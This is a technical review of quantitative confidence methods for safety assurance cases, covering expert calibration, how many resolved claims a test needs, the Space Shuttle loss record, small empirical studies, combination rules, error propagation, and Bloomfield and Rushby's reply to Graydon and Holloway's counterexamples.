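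These findings fit the Classical Model data better than they might seem to. Performance weighting is more complicated than a simple average, but its supporters have tested the two against each other and published the results. Equal weights perform well on calibration. An analyst with good calibration questions has reason to use performance weighting, especially if the equal-weight range is too wide to be useful. Without such questions, the evidence favours equal weights over any more elaborate scheme.

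### Where experts deserve extra weight

Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement may well deserve special standing, but only for well-understood local causes. An engineer who predicts how a loaded beam will bend, or how a fire will spread through a building, can extrapolate from the present state of the system using a few physical laws. Short-term weather forecasters do the same and also find out the next day whether they were right. Experts lose this advantage when nobody is sure which causes matter. Their example is climate change, where predicting how a given rate of emissions will affect temperature is very different from predicting how governments will respond.

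Experience does not build skill without feedback. A structural engineer can compare calculations with test loads, but someone who estimates the chance of a major accident may work a whole career without learning whether the estimates were good. Superforecasters had plenty of feedback, though mostly on political news, so their success may reflect knowledge of current affairs as much as a general talent for probability. Rae and Alexander see no way to identify good risk forecasters except by their past performance, and for rare, severe accidents there are too few past events to judge that performance.

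## Why confidence figures for safety claims are hard to test

If an assessor rates the claim "hazard A is eliminated" at 90%, nobody can score that figure the way an analyst using the Classical Model scores an expert's answer about salmonella in ground beef. The beef question asked for a definite count, the experts answered with ranges, and the analyst already knew the correct answer. A confidence figure in an assurance case usually has no definite count, no range and no known answer to check it against.

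The event is vague, because "eliminated" can mean "cannot occur" or only "occurs less than once in a million hours", and a sensible assessor would give a different figure for each. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes a dependability case as reasoning that supports a claim at a particular level of confidence. The figure has to be read with its claim, because the same evidence might justify 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands but only 60% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000.

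A confidence figure of 90% alone also doesn't show how firmly the assessor holds it. One assessor may have studied the hazard for months, while another may have read only a summary and would drop to 60% after one difficult question. A stated range or a record of their reasons would distinguish them. But Strigini points out that experts may not know which rules they applied. If they could write the rules down in full, the case could rest on those rules instead of the experts' authority.

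Strigini also argues that to justify trusting a particular expert's judgement, an assurance case would have to show that the expert has enough relevant experience and a record of accurate judgement in similar circumstances. He finds that assurance cases seldom include such an argument and doubts that it would be sound in many important applications. The judgements may still be accurate, but nobody has evidence that they are.

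An organisation could define its claims precisely, ask for ranges and record the reasons without much trouble. Building a track record is harder, because somebody has to find out later whether each claim was true.

### How many resolved claims a test needs

A claim resolves when somebody learns whether it was true. Suppose researchers collect claims that assessors have accepted, and every claim that has resolved so far was true. If 5% of accepted claims were really false, the chance that n independent claims would all turn out true is 0.95^n. To rule out a 5% error rate at the 95% level, this chance has to be below 0.05:

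n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The researchers therefore need 59 resolved claims. Ruling out a 1% error rate takes 299, the same number as for a kind of argument step that holds at least 99% of the time. Each false claim they find raises the requirement:

| False claims found | Resolved claims to rule out a 5% error rate | Resolved claims to rule out a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
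| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good assessor could easily fail a test with so few claims. An assessor whose true error rate is 1% has only a 55% chance of judging 59 claims without a mistake. Finer distinctions need more data. Researchers need about 200 claims rated at 95% to have an 80% chance of showing that such claims are true more than 90% of the time.

It takes far fewer claims to expose a bad assessor, as with the ten-question test of experts' ranges. If a calibrated assessor rates ten claims at 99%, there is only a 0.4% chance that two or more will turn out false.

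All these numbers hold only if the claims are independent. A single safety case may contain hundreds of claims, but one mistake can make many of them false, as when Hobbs and colleagues' faulty test equipment cast doubt on every test that had used it. Fifty-nine claims from one project may therefore provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

### Why safety claims seldom resolve

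Suppose a machine is claimed to fail dangerously less than once per million hours, and 50 such machines each run for 5,000 hours a year, or 250,000 hours in total. If the true rate is 2 per million hours, the claim is false, but there is still a 61% chance that the first year will pass without a dangerous failure. If the true rate is just under 1 per million hours, the claim is true, but there is a 22% chance of at least one dangerous failure in that year. Whether a dangerous failure occurs in the first year therefore doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

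The owners would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to support the claim at 95% confidence, which would take the fleet twelve years. By then they will probably have changed the software, the maintenance schedule or the way they use the machines, so the result would describe an older version of the system.

A claim that a hazard cannot occur is easier to refute, since one occurrence is enough. But no amount of operation can confirm it.

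Decisions based on confidence ratings also limit which claims get tested. If an assessor has low confidence in a claim, the developers do more work or the regulator refuses permission, so the system never runs in the state the assessor judged. Researchers therefore see outcomes mainly for claims with high ratings. To find out whether the ratings are reliable, they would also need to know how often claims with lower ratings, such as 60%, turn out true.

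Some claims lower in the argument can be checked much sooner. An assessor could state a probability that a second review will find another serious fault, or that an independent measurement will confirm the reported test coverage, and learn the answer within weeks. A company could collect 59 such results fairly quickly. They would be useful calibration questions, but Bolger and Rowe's doubt would still apply, because skill at predicting review findings may not carry over to judging whether a hazard list is complete.

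### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which there was enough experience to check a safety estimate. The event was easy to define, NASA flew the vehicle many times, and the risk was high enough that losses occurred. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers.

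NASA flew 135 Space Shuttle missions, losing Challenger on the 25th and Columbia on the 113th. If the risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. With a risk of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%.

These estimates are failure probabilities, not confidence figures, but anyone who believed the risk was 1 in 100,000 must have been very confident that it was below 1 in 1,000. That confidence was almost certainly misplaced, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 would have produced two or more losses in only 0.8% of programmes of this length.

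Before Challenger, the Shuttle had completed 24 flights without losing a crew. That record would be almost certain if the risk per flight were 1 in 100,000, as managers claimed, but it would also occur 79% of the time if the risk were 1 in 100. Until the accident, the flight record therefore slightly favoured the managers' estimate, and it would have misled anyone who used it alone to settle the dispute.

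NASA later used its final risk model, which drew on what it had learned over the whole programme, to estimate that the early flights had carried a risk of roughly 1 in 10 each. That is about ten times as high as the most pessimistic estimates that Feynman reported. At that risk, completing the first 24 flights safely would have been unlikely but possible, with an 8% chance, and the chance of at most one loss in the first 25 would have been 27%. But NASA's retrospective figure comes from a model, so it can't be used as the true value for scoring the earlier estimates.

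The Space Shuttle's complete record of two losses in 135 flights gives an average loss rate of about 1 in 68, with a 90% interval from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 21. That average covers vehicles that NASA modified repeatedly. Thirty years of flights were enough to reject a rate of 1 in 100,000 but not to distinguish 1 in 50 from 1 in 200. Most safety cases concern systems that their owners expect to be much safer than the Shuttle, so their records will be even less informative.

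### An experiment with students

Because outcomes are scarce, developers have tested their confidence methods in other ways. Graydon and Holloway found two empirical assessments, both carried out by the designers of the method being tested.

In *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, Cyra and Górski (2011) had assessors use words instead of numbers. An assessor rates each premise on a four-grade decision scale from "rejectable" to "acceptable", and their confidence in that decision on a six-grade scale from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". The method converts these grades into Dempster–Shafer values and combines them by a rule that depends on the kind of argument step. Cyra and Górski had no evidence that the grades are evenly spaced, so they looked for the spacing that best reproduced people's judgements.

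Cyra and Górski recruited 31 final-year Master's students in information technology, who attended a two-hour lecture on such arguments. The students worked in three groups, each assigned one kind of argument step. Each student was given five small arguments with ratings for the premises, or for the separate lines of support, and rated the conclusion. They did this for ten random sets of ratings per argument, making 50 judgements each, and then repeated ten of them. Cyra and Górski excluded some students for leaving answers out, giving answers that seemed illogical or, in one case, cheating, and analysed the remaining 24 questionnaires.

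The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) differences, where 1 is the distance between neighbouring grades, such as "with high confidence" and "with very high confidence":

| Kind of step | Student's first and repeated ratings: confidence | Student's first and repeated ratings: decision | Student and method: confidence | Student and method: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lines of support | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
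| Premises that each cover part of the conclusion | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Premises that are all necessary | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Students differed from their own earlier answers by 0.62 to 1.03 grades, and the method differed from the students by 0.66 to 1.10. Cyra and Górski conclude that the method matched the students about as well as the data allowed.

That conclusion is a little generous to the method. If a student's ratings scatter randomly around a settled opinion, two ratings differ from each other by √2 times as much as one rating differs from the opinion. A method that reproduced every student's settled opinion would therefore have an error of about 0.71 times the difference between repeated ratings. For confidence in the first row, that minimum is 0.73 of a grade, but the method's error was 1.06. In five of the six comparisons, the error was about 1.5 to 1.8 times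 the minimum. It came close to the minimum only for decisions about steps with all-necessary premises.

The bigger limitation is that Cyra and Górski measured "accuracy" as the distance between a student's rating and the method's result, when nobody knew the right answer for any of the arguments. If the students were all too confident, a method that fitted their ratings perfectly would overstate confidence as well. Excluding students whose answers looked illogical also made agreement with a logical rule more likely.

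Graydon and Holloway call the results encouraging, but object that Cyra and Górski used the same data to adjust the method and to assess it. This is the less serious of their two concerns, because Cyra and Górski adjusted only six numbers for each rule and fitted them to between 300 and 500 ratings. The other is that a few students judging five simple arguments of each kind may not represent professionals judging real safety cases.

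Graydon and Holloway's own trial of the method shows that a conversion from words to numbers can seem reasonable for a small argument and still give a strange result for a large one. They entered an argument over 20 hazards into Cyra and Górski's tool. They rated the control of four hazards "for sure", of thirteen "with very high confidence" and of three "with high confidence", and the tool returned "very low confidence" that the system was safe. The rule for necessary premises multiplies the beliefs together, so small doubts accumulate. If "very high confidence" meant 0.9, for example, the thirteen premises with that rating would alone reduce belief to 0.25.

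### A survey of safety experts

Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014) tested the method in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* by asking practitioners their opinion of it. An assessor answers checklist questions about a piece of evidence, for example whether an independent person verified the hazard log, and states a confidence in each answer. A program then combines the answers. Nair and colleagues sent a presentation, a demonstration video and a questionnaire to safety experts they knew, and also posted them on LinkedIn. Nine people responded, and six agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence.

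Graydon and Holloway report that, of the 21 respondents to a later version of the survey, 4 strongly agreed that assessments would be more accurate, 9 agreed, and 8 neither agreed nor disagreed. That 13 agreed is a fair sign that practitioners found the idea attractive, but they couldn't tell from watching a presentation whether the method's figures are right. Graydon and Holloway add that people in surveys sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want, a particular risk when the researchers have invited their own acquaintances.

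A mistake in the method's worked example shows that such approval guarantees little. The calculation for a hazard log assigns 9.9% of belief to "medium" trustworthiness, 45.2% to "high" and 28.1% to "very high", and leaves 16.8% uncommitted. Nair and colleagues report the result as "medium" because they take the third of the five numbers, 0.099, to be the median. Graydon and Holloway point out that this procedure would return "medium" whatever the numbers were. Yet all nine respondents to the 2014 survey agreed that the results were easy to interpret. They may not have seen this example, but an opinion survey is a poor way to find such errors.

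### What practitioners say

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and averaged 16 years' experience in the field. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative confidence methods, one had a positive opinion, and the other five had no opinion or gave unclear answers.

Several of the interviewees' reasons match Graydon and Holloway's objection. One doubted that engineers who understand their processes well can turn that understanding into a number. Another pointed out that two assessors might choose totally different figures, with no way to decide whom to trust. A third imagined telling a regulator that a system was safe "with 86% confidence" and then having to prove the 86%.

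Neither these opinions nor the favourable survey shows whether the methods are accurate. Eleven of the thirteen critics knew about quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system, and another first heard of them during the interview. Of the two people who had used one, one liked it and the other gave no clear opinion. Diemert and colleagues also recruited from their own professional networks, so the group may not be typical.

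The interviews are better evidence of how few figures exist to check. Only 2 of the 19 experienced practitioners said they had ever calculated confidence for a real system, so researchers would probably have very few figures to compare with later events. Only 6 said they had used any kind of confidence assessment, quantitative or not, to support a decision to deploy a system. Assurance cases are also usually confidential.

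Nine interviewees raised the problem of how to become confident in a confidence assessment, and some saw the same problem in qualitative methods. For instance, an assessor who looks for reasons to doubt a claim has no clear rule for when to stop.

### Three tests of a confidence method

Graydon and Holloway suggest three properties that researchers could test: repeatability, stability across equivalent arguments, and predictive power.

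Researchers would test repeatability by giving a group of typical assessors the same argument and the same method. If their results differed widely, the method would not be measuring confidence. Agreement would prove much less, since a method that always returned "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. Cyra and Górski's experiment includes a small version of this test. They reported how closely each student's assessments matched when repeated after a short time, but not how closely different students agreed with one another.

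Stability matters because two competent engineers will write different arguments for the same system. If both arguments are acceptable, a method should give them similar figures. Graydon and Holloway construct an example in which Ayoub and colleagues' method does not. A system has 21 hazards, and the evidence that one of them is under control is nearly worthless. Averaging over the hazards with equal weights gives a belief of 0.765 that all of them are under control. If the engineers describe 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single broader hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the badly supported hazard becomes one of three and the average falls to 0.555.

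Graydon and Holloway print 0.079 for this second version, apparently because they divided the sum for three hazards by 21. The correct drop is much smaller than theirs and does not support their statement that the method would accept one version and reject the other. It is still large for a difference in wording alone. A proper test would also need arguments that different engineers had actually written, to show how often such differences arise in practice.

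Predictive power is the most important property of a confidence method and the hardest to test. Graydon and Holloway argue that a method is not measuring confidence if systems with high calculated confidence don't have fewer accidents and incidents than systems with low confidence. If 1% of high-confidence systems and 3% of low-confidence systems had a serious accident within ten years, researchers would need about 770 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

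Counting less serious incidents would make the test far more practical. If 10% of the high-confidence systems and 30% of the low-confidence ones had an incident that contradicted a claim in the safety case, about 60 systems in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would still need access to confidential cases and a confidence figure recorded before each system went into service. They would also have to assume that a method that predicts minor incidents can also predict major accidents.

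In 2004, Strigini called for research into how often assurance cases prove accurate. Twenty years later, Diemert and colleagues still listed confirming that confidence methods are trustworthy as a task for researchers, which suggests that nobody had yet run any of the three tests convincingly. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) evaluates the Certus method more thoroughly than most earlier proposers evaluated theirs. He includes a case study and analyses how belief spreads through an argument, how sensitive the result is, how the effort grows with the size of the case and what kinds of reasoning the language can express. The sensitivity analysis is relevant to stability, but analysing the calculation can't show whether two assessors would enter the same beliefs, or whether the systems they believe in most have the fewest accidents.

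## What poor inputs do to a calculated confidence

Graydon and Holloway's objection would be much weaker if wrong inputs barely changed the calculated confidence. Simple arithmetic is enough to check this, unlike the accuracy of a safety claim. The size of the change depends heavily on the rule that combines the figures and on whether the errors are all in the same direction.

### The combination rules

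Suppose a conclusion rests on three claims, with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. Bloomfield and Rushby put these figures through each of the rules they discuss, with the following results:

| Rule | Calculation | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | The conclusion needs all three claims, which may be related in any way | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | The conclusion needs all three claims, and they are independent | 0.612 |
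| Chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | The conclusion needs all three claims, and each later figure takes the earlier claims as true | 0.761 |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | Each claim covers a separate, known share of the risk | 0.865 |
| Largest figure | 0.90 | Each claim supports the conclusion alone, and their support overlaps completely | 0.90 |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | Each claim supports the conclusion alone, and the doubts are independent | 0.997 |

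The sum of doubts is the most cautious rule. A confidence of 0.90 leaves a doubt of 0.10, and the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the three doubts, 0.45. The chance that all three claims are true is therefore at least 0.55, which is called a Fréchet lower bound. It is that low only if no two of the claims are ever false together. If the doubts overlap completely, the chance rises to its maximum of 0.80, the confidence in the weakest claim. If the conclusion needs all three claims, its confidence should therefore lie between 0.55 and 0.80.

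The weighted average lies above this range because it gives the share of the risk that the claims cover, assuming that only one part of the risk matters at a time. That assumption may suit a system that operates in one of three environments on any given day, but it does not suit the claim "every hazard is controlled", which can't be more probable than its least probable part.

Bloomfield and Rushby used the product and the sum of doubts in their earlier work but no longer recommend them for general use, because confidence in the top claim always came out very low and hardly depended on the shape of the argument. But a low figure can be correct. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which applies their approach to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, notes that small doubts at the bottom of a typical large argument can add up to a significant one. If a conclusion needs every claim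 beneath it, the calculation should reflect that dependence.

The same three figures give results from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on the rule. An assessor who picks a rule is judging how the claims are related, and that judgement needs a source as much as the figures do. Where the relationship is unknown, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rules to see whether the difference matters.

### How errors grow

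Suppose an assessor rates every claim at 0.99, but claims with this rating are really true only 95% of the time. The table shows the calculated confidence and, after the slash, what it should have been:

| Number of claims | Product | Sum of doubts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.82 / 0.36 | 0.80 / 0 | 0.99 / 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.67 / 0.13 | 0.60 / 0 | 0.99 / 0.95 |

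Under the product rule, an error of four percentage points in each input becomes an error of 18 points with five claims and 46 points with twenty. Beyond about 40 claims the error shrinks, but only because the results with and without it both approach zero. Averaging keeps the error at four points however many claims there are. This helps when the inputs are poor, but it can also hide a serious problem with one hazard.

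Multiplying doubts together compounds the errors in them. If two independent lines of support are each estimated to leave a doubt of 1%, the combined doubt is 1 in 10,000. If the real doubts are 5%, the combined doubt is 1 in 400, which is 25 times as high. With three lines, it rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 8,000, which is 125 times as high. The confidence figure for two lines only drops from 0.9999 to 0.9975, so a reader could easily overlook the error.

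Errors in the strength of argument steps accumulate in the same way as errors in evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* works through a small example in which every step from premise to conclusion has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with full belief in all the cited evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86. The missing 0.14 comes from the figures for the steps, which the paper sets by hand to illustrate the method. (One claim in the example has no evidence at all, but a parallel claim makes up for it.)

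A calculated figure also gives no sign of how good its inputs were. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, point out that a number does not show how someone arrived at it, and that the strength of the knowledge behind it gets lost as the number moves up the argument. Suppose one input of 0.95 comes from hundreds of checks, while a second input of 0.95 is a guess that could reasonably have been anything from 0.70 to 0.99. Their product is 0.90, the same as if both came from hundreds of checks, but other reasonable guesses would have put it anywhere from 0.67 to 0.94.

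### Why a shared bias does not average out

Some errors cancel out. Suppose twenty claims each have a 0.97 chance of being true, and an assessor who can't judge so finely enters 0.99 for some and 0.95 for others at random. The correct product is 0.54. The calculated product is also 0.54 if the assessor happens to enter ten of each. Over many such random entries, it would fall between 0.50 and 0.59 about three times in four.

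If the assessor is an optimist and enters 0.99 for all twenty entries, the product is 0.82, even though each error is no larger than before. Random choice would produce twenty optimistic entries in a row only about once in a million assessments.

Consider a sum of doubts over twenty claims, where each entry is wrong by two percentage points. If the errors are random, the error in the total typically grows with the square root of the number of claims, so it is about √20 × 2, or 9 points. If the errors are all in the same direction, the error in the total grows in proportion to the number of claims and reaches 20 × 2 = 40 points. An average of the twenty figures would be wrong by about half a point in the random case and by two points in the biased one.

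Asking more experts removes only the random part of their error. Most experts in the Classical Model studies were overconfident, and averaging their answers helped because their narrow ranges lay in different places, so the combined range was wider. If a panel's members all agree too readily that a hazard list is complete, averaging their answers won't widen the range.

A shared bias can also enter through the evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics* converts counts into belief and uncertainty. With r favourable results and s unfavourable ones,

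belief = r / (r + s + 2) and uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Eighteen favourable results and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.10. The rule for combining independent sources in effect adds their counts. If an analyst calculates five performance measures from the same eighteen results and enters them as five independent sources, the count becomes 90. Belief rises to 0.98 and uncertainty falls to 0.02 without any new data, and any mistake in the original results is counted five times.

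The paper acknowledges that several measures often rely on the same dataset or AI model, which violates the independence assumption. Its averaging rule for dependent sources would leave belief at 0.90 in this example, but the analyst has to notice the dependence and choose that rule. The paper leaves a systematic treatment of dependent evidence to future work.

### Small doubts in a risk figure

Whether 99% confidence is enough depends on the decision. For a decision based on how often a system will fail, the remaining 1% of doubt can matter more than everything the assessor knows about the system.

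Bloomfield and colleagues showed this in 2007 with an expert who is willing to state only one thing: a confidence of 1 − x that a system's probability of failure on demand is no higher than y. The expert doesn't say how bad the system might be if this claim is false, so the cautious assumption is that it would then fail every time. If the claim is true, the worst case is a failure probability of exactly y. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

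(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

For the claim that the system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, the bound depends on confidence as follows:

| Confidence in the claim | Failure probability it supports |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 99.91% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | about 1 in 100 |
| 90% | about 1 in 10 |

To support even the weaker figure of 1 in 1,000, the expert needs x + y − xy = 0.001, where x is the doubt and y is the claimed figure. With y = 0.0001, this gives x = 0.0009, or 99.91% confidence. At 99% confidence, the doubt accounts for almost all of the bound, so improving the system until the claim is 1 in a million would hardly lower the bound.

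Nobody is likely to confirm that an expert's 99.91% confidence is accurate. By the earlier reasoning for resolved claims, that would take about 3,300 independent claims with this rating, all of which turned out true. If the requirement is 1 in 100,000, the expert needs more than 99.999% confidence, and confirming it would take about 300,000 claims. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anybody would believe them if they did. In a follow-up, *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues nevertheless consider a continuing role for expert judgement inevitable, because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge.

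The bound is harsh because few systems with a false reliability claim fail on every demand. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder assumption, that the expert is certain of being wrong by no more than a factor of 100. In the example, the failure probability then can't exceed 1 in 100 even if the claim is false, and about 91% confidence is enough to support 1 in 1,000. But they consider this assumption harder to defend, and the cap of 1 in 100 also needs a source. If the expert is only 99.9% sure of the cap, the remaining 0.1% of doubt could by itself account for the full 1 in 1,000.

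They also calculated the effect with a more realistic spread of belief, a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high failure probabilities. Suppose the most likely failure probability is 0.003, and the expert is 67% confident that the true value is below 0.01. The average failure probability is then 0.01, more than three times the most likely value. The worst-case formula would give 0.34 for the same confidence. The effect of doubt therefore depends on how high the expert thinks the failure probability could be, which a single confidence figure doesn't show.

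In an experiment, Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve safety experts from several European countries to judge a safety function in a published case study. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 1 in 100, yet their stated beliefs implied an average of about 1 in 100. Anyone who heard only the 90% figure would have thought the system was comfortably better than 1 in 100.

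Assessors often deal with this problem by claiming less than the evidence suggests. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, assessors weakened the reliability claim by a factor of ten because they had doubts about how developers had produced the protection software. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a factor of a hundred where a case relies mainly on process compliance and expert judgement. The size of the discount is also a judgement, but discounting makes the claim more conservative.

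### When the rule is at fault

In these examples, the rules are sound but the inputs are poor. In many of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, the problem is the method, which returns a reassuring result even though the inputs accurately describe a bad situation.

One of Graydon and Holloway's examples applies the method of Ayoub and colleagues to a system with 21 hazards. At first, the evidence is good for every hazard, and belief in the safety claim is 0.801. Then somebody discovers that the engineers entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, so the proof about one hazard doesn't show what it should. Graydon and Holloway change the rating of that evidence to 0.05 for the claim and 0.90 against it, but belief in the safety claim drops only to 0.765. In another version, operating records show one hazard occurring far more often than the safety case allows, and belief is still 0.777.

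The equal-weight average explains both results. Each hazard counts for one twenty-first of the total, so losing all support for one lowers the result by at most about five percentage points. Multiplying the beliefs instead would give 0.0006 for the case with the faulty proof, which is appropriately low, but it would also give only 0.009 for the case with good evidence throughout. Neither rule separates the two cases in a way that would help a regulator, who can find the useful information in the rating for the one bad hazard without any calculation.

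Graydon and Holloway found this kind of masking in six of the twelve methods. When they tested Zeng, Lu and Zhong's method with very high confidence in three safety requirements and very low confidence in the fourth, it still assigned 97.3% of belief to "very high confidence" in the system's safety, compared with 98.8% when all four requirements had good evidence.

Three methods were also sensitive to how engineers divide up the hazards. In Ayoub and colleagues' method, the corrected result drops from 0.765 to 0.555 when 19 hazards are combined into one. In Yamamoto's method, a system with ten hazards, nine with the top rating of 2 and one with poor evidence, gets an overall rating of 1.85, or "strongly satisfied". If the engineers describe the nine as a single hazard, the rating falls to 1.25, or "satisfied", although the system hasn't changed.

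The results of these scope examples depend on the weights. If the nine hazards carry 90% of the risk, the single hazard that replaces them should carry 90% as well, and the rating would stay at 1.85. Graydon and Holloway recognise that equal weights may cause the sensitivity to scope. Risk-based weights would remove it, but they require accident rates that are hard to find.

A pattern in the SERENE manual has a flaw that more accurate inputs would not fix. The analyst describes how often failures occur and how severe they are, then combines the two descriptions into a figure for safety. Graydon and Holloway compare two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities. The worst failure has a frequency of one in a billion in the first system and one in a thousand in the second, which makes the second system's total risk about a million times as high. The pattern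 gives identical results for both because the analyst never enters which severity belongs to which frequency.

Graydon and Holloway test the method of Nair and colleagues by imagining two safety engineers with a long record of incompetence, one who writes the hazard log and one who independently checks it. The method's checklist includes questions on whether the checker is independent, the manager is identified, attendance records exist and there is information about the staff's competence. An assessor can truthfully answer yes to all four, since a record of incompetence is information about competence. The method then produces a rating of very high trustworthiness. The questions are at fault here, because correct answers to them don't establish that the log is any good.

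### Confidence in the hazard list

The clearest counterexample uses the argument that system S is safe because hazards A and B have been eliminated. Zhao and colleagues originally put confidence that the hazard list is complete at 85%. Graydon and Holloway change this to 99.9% and then to 0.1%, keeping the other figures the same. The calculated confidence that S is safe falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%, even though an assessor who enters 0.1% is almost certain that the engineers have missed a hazard.

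The cause lies in the small table that combines completeness with whether engineers could have obtained information about missing hazards. Confidence in S is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × P(list incomplete) × P(information obtainable)),

where 0.9 is the confidence that A and B have been eliminated. The factor of 0.2 comes from that table. Because of it, confidence can never fall below 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, no matter what the assessor believes about the hazard list.

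The printed results are also inconsistent with one of the listed inputs. Zhao and colleagues' original 89% and Graydon and Holloway's 86.4% both match a 20% probability that the information was obtainable, but the listed probability is 85%. With 85%, confidence in S would fall to 74.7% when the assessor almost completely distrusts the list. This is a larger drop than Graydon and Holloway report, but the result is still far too high.

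This example is hard to classify as either bad rules or bad inputs. The network calculates correctly from its table, and an analyst could replace the table. If an incomplete list always made the premises inadequate, the factor of 0.2 would become 1, whether or not the information was obtainable, and confidence would fall to 0.09%. The method gives a sensible answer only if somebody supplies sensible conditional probabilities, and these are among the figures that lack a source.

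### Rejecting unsound arguments first

Bloomfield and Rushby replied to these counterexamples in December 2025. Their main defence is that an argument has to pass checks on its logic and on possible doubts before assessors calculate any confidence. If the evidence about one of 21 hazards were strongly unfavourable, nobody could accept the claim that this hazard is under control. The claim above it would lack support, and the assessment would stop until the engineers had dealt with the problem. In the March 2026 version of their report, they still rank the calculation below these checks and recommend it as an additional tool.

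For the hazard list, Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication gives 76.5% when confidence in completeness is 85%, as before, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%. They would reject the third case before calculating anything, but with Graydon and Holloway's figure of 0.1%, the product would be 0.09%. (Bloomfield and Rushby misstate this input as 0.01%.) The product falls when confidence in the list falls, as it should.

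The reply works well against extreme cases. Intermediate cases are less clear, because somebody has to decide how much doubt makes a claim unacceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby later use a figure of 85% confidence in the hazard list in a calculation, so a 15% chance of a missing hazard apparently need not stop the assessment. They require assessors to show that the risk from any remaining doubt is below some threshold, but they usually describe the threshold in words. For example, ten minor doubts might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

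A claim that passes the check with moderate confidence may barely change the average. Suppose 20 of 21 hazards have confidence of 0.95 and the other has 0.60. With equal weights, the average is 0.933, compared with 0.95 if all 21 had the higher figure. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a calculation can reveal a weakly supported claim that the logical check missed, but the average they recommend for arguments over hazards would reveal very little here. The assessor could find the weak claim by looking at the separate figures or, as they also suggest, by using the product as a warning sign. In this example, the product falls from 0.34 to 0.22.

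Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about scope is weaker. They describe two claims with confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the stronger claim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because confidence in each part should change when engineers divide a claim. They compare it to splitting a test campaign into ten smaller campaigns, each of which gives less confidence than the whole. But splitting a hazard also makes each claim narrower and easier to satisfy, so confidence in the parts could go up. The weights in their formula provide a better answer, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the original claim's half of the risk.

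### The objection that remains

Bloomfield and Rushby's reply deals with how a method combines figures but does not identify a trustworthy source for them, so the source-data objection still stands. They acknowledge that confidence assessments are subjective judgements, preferably ones on which people reach consensus. Consensus can reduce random disagreement between assessors, but it can't remove a bias they share.

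A Bayesian network in the same report shows how much can depend on an unsupported figure. It models a program's correctness, its specification and its tests, using probabilities that Bloomfield and Rushby describe as "plucked from the air". Confidence that the program is correct is 99.49% after it passes its tests, but the assumed probabilities already imply 98.5% before any testing. In this model a correct program passes 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by only about three. With evidence of the same strength, an assessor who started at 50% would reach only 75%. If the program fails its tests, the model gives 59% confidence that it is correct.

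Bloomfield and Rushby defend this example by arguing that the relationships among the values matter more than the values themselves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* similarly reports that, in earlier work, they attached little significance to the absolute figures for higher-level claims and recommended using them only for comparison.

Comparing designs demands less accuracy from the inputs, but poor inputs can still produce the wrong ranking. Suppose the argument for design A has five necessary claims, each rated 0.99, and the argument for design B has two, each rated 0.97. The products are 0.951 for A and 0.941 for B, so A ranks slightly higher. If every doubt is five times as large as the assessor thinks, the correct figures are 0.77 for A and 0.72 for B, and the ranking is unchanged. If every confidence figure is instead four percentage points too high, the correct figure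 for A is still 0.77, but the figure for B is 0.86, so B should have ranked first. An assessor relying on the ranking therefore needs to know what kind of bias the inputs contain.

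## Methods that ask less of expert numbers

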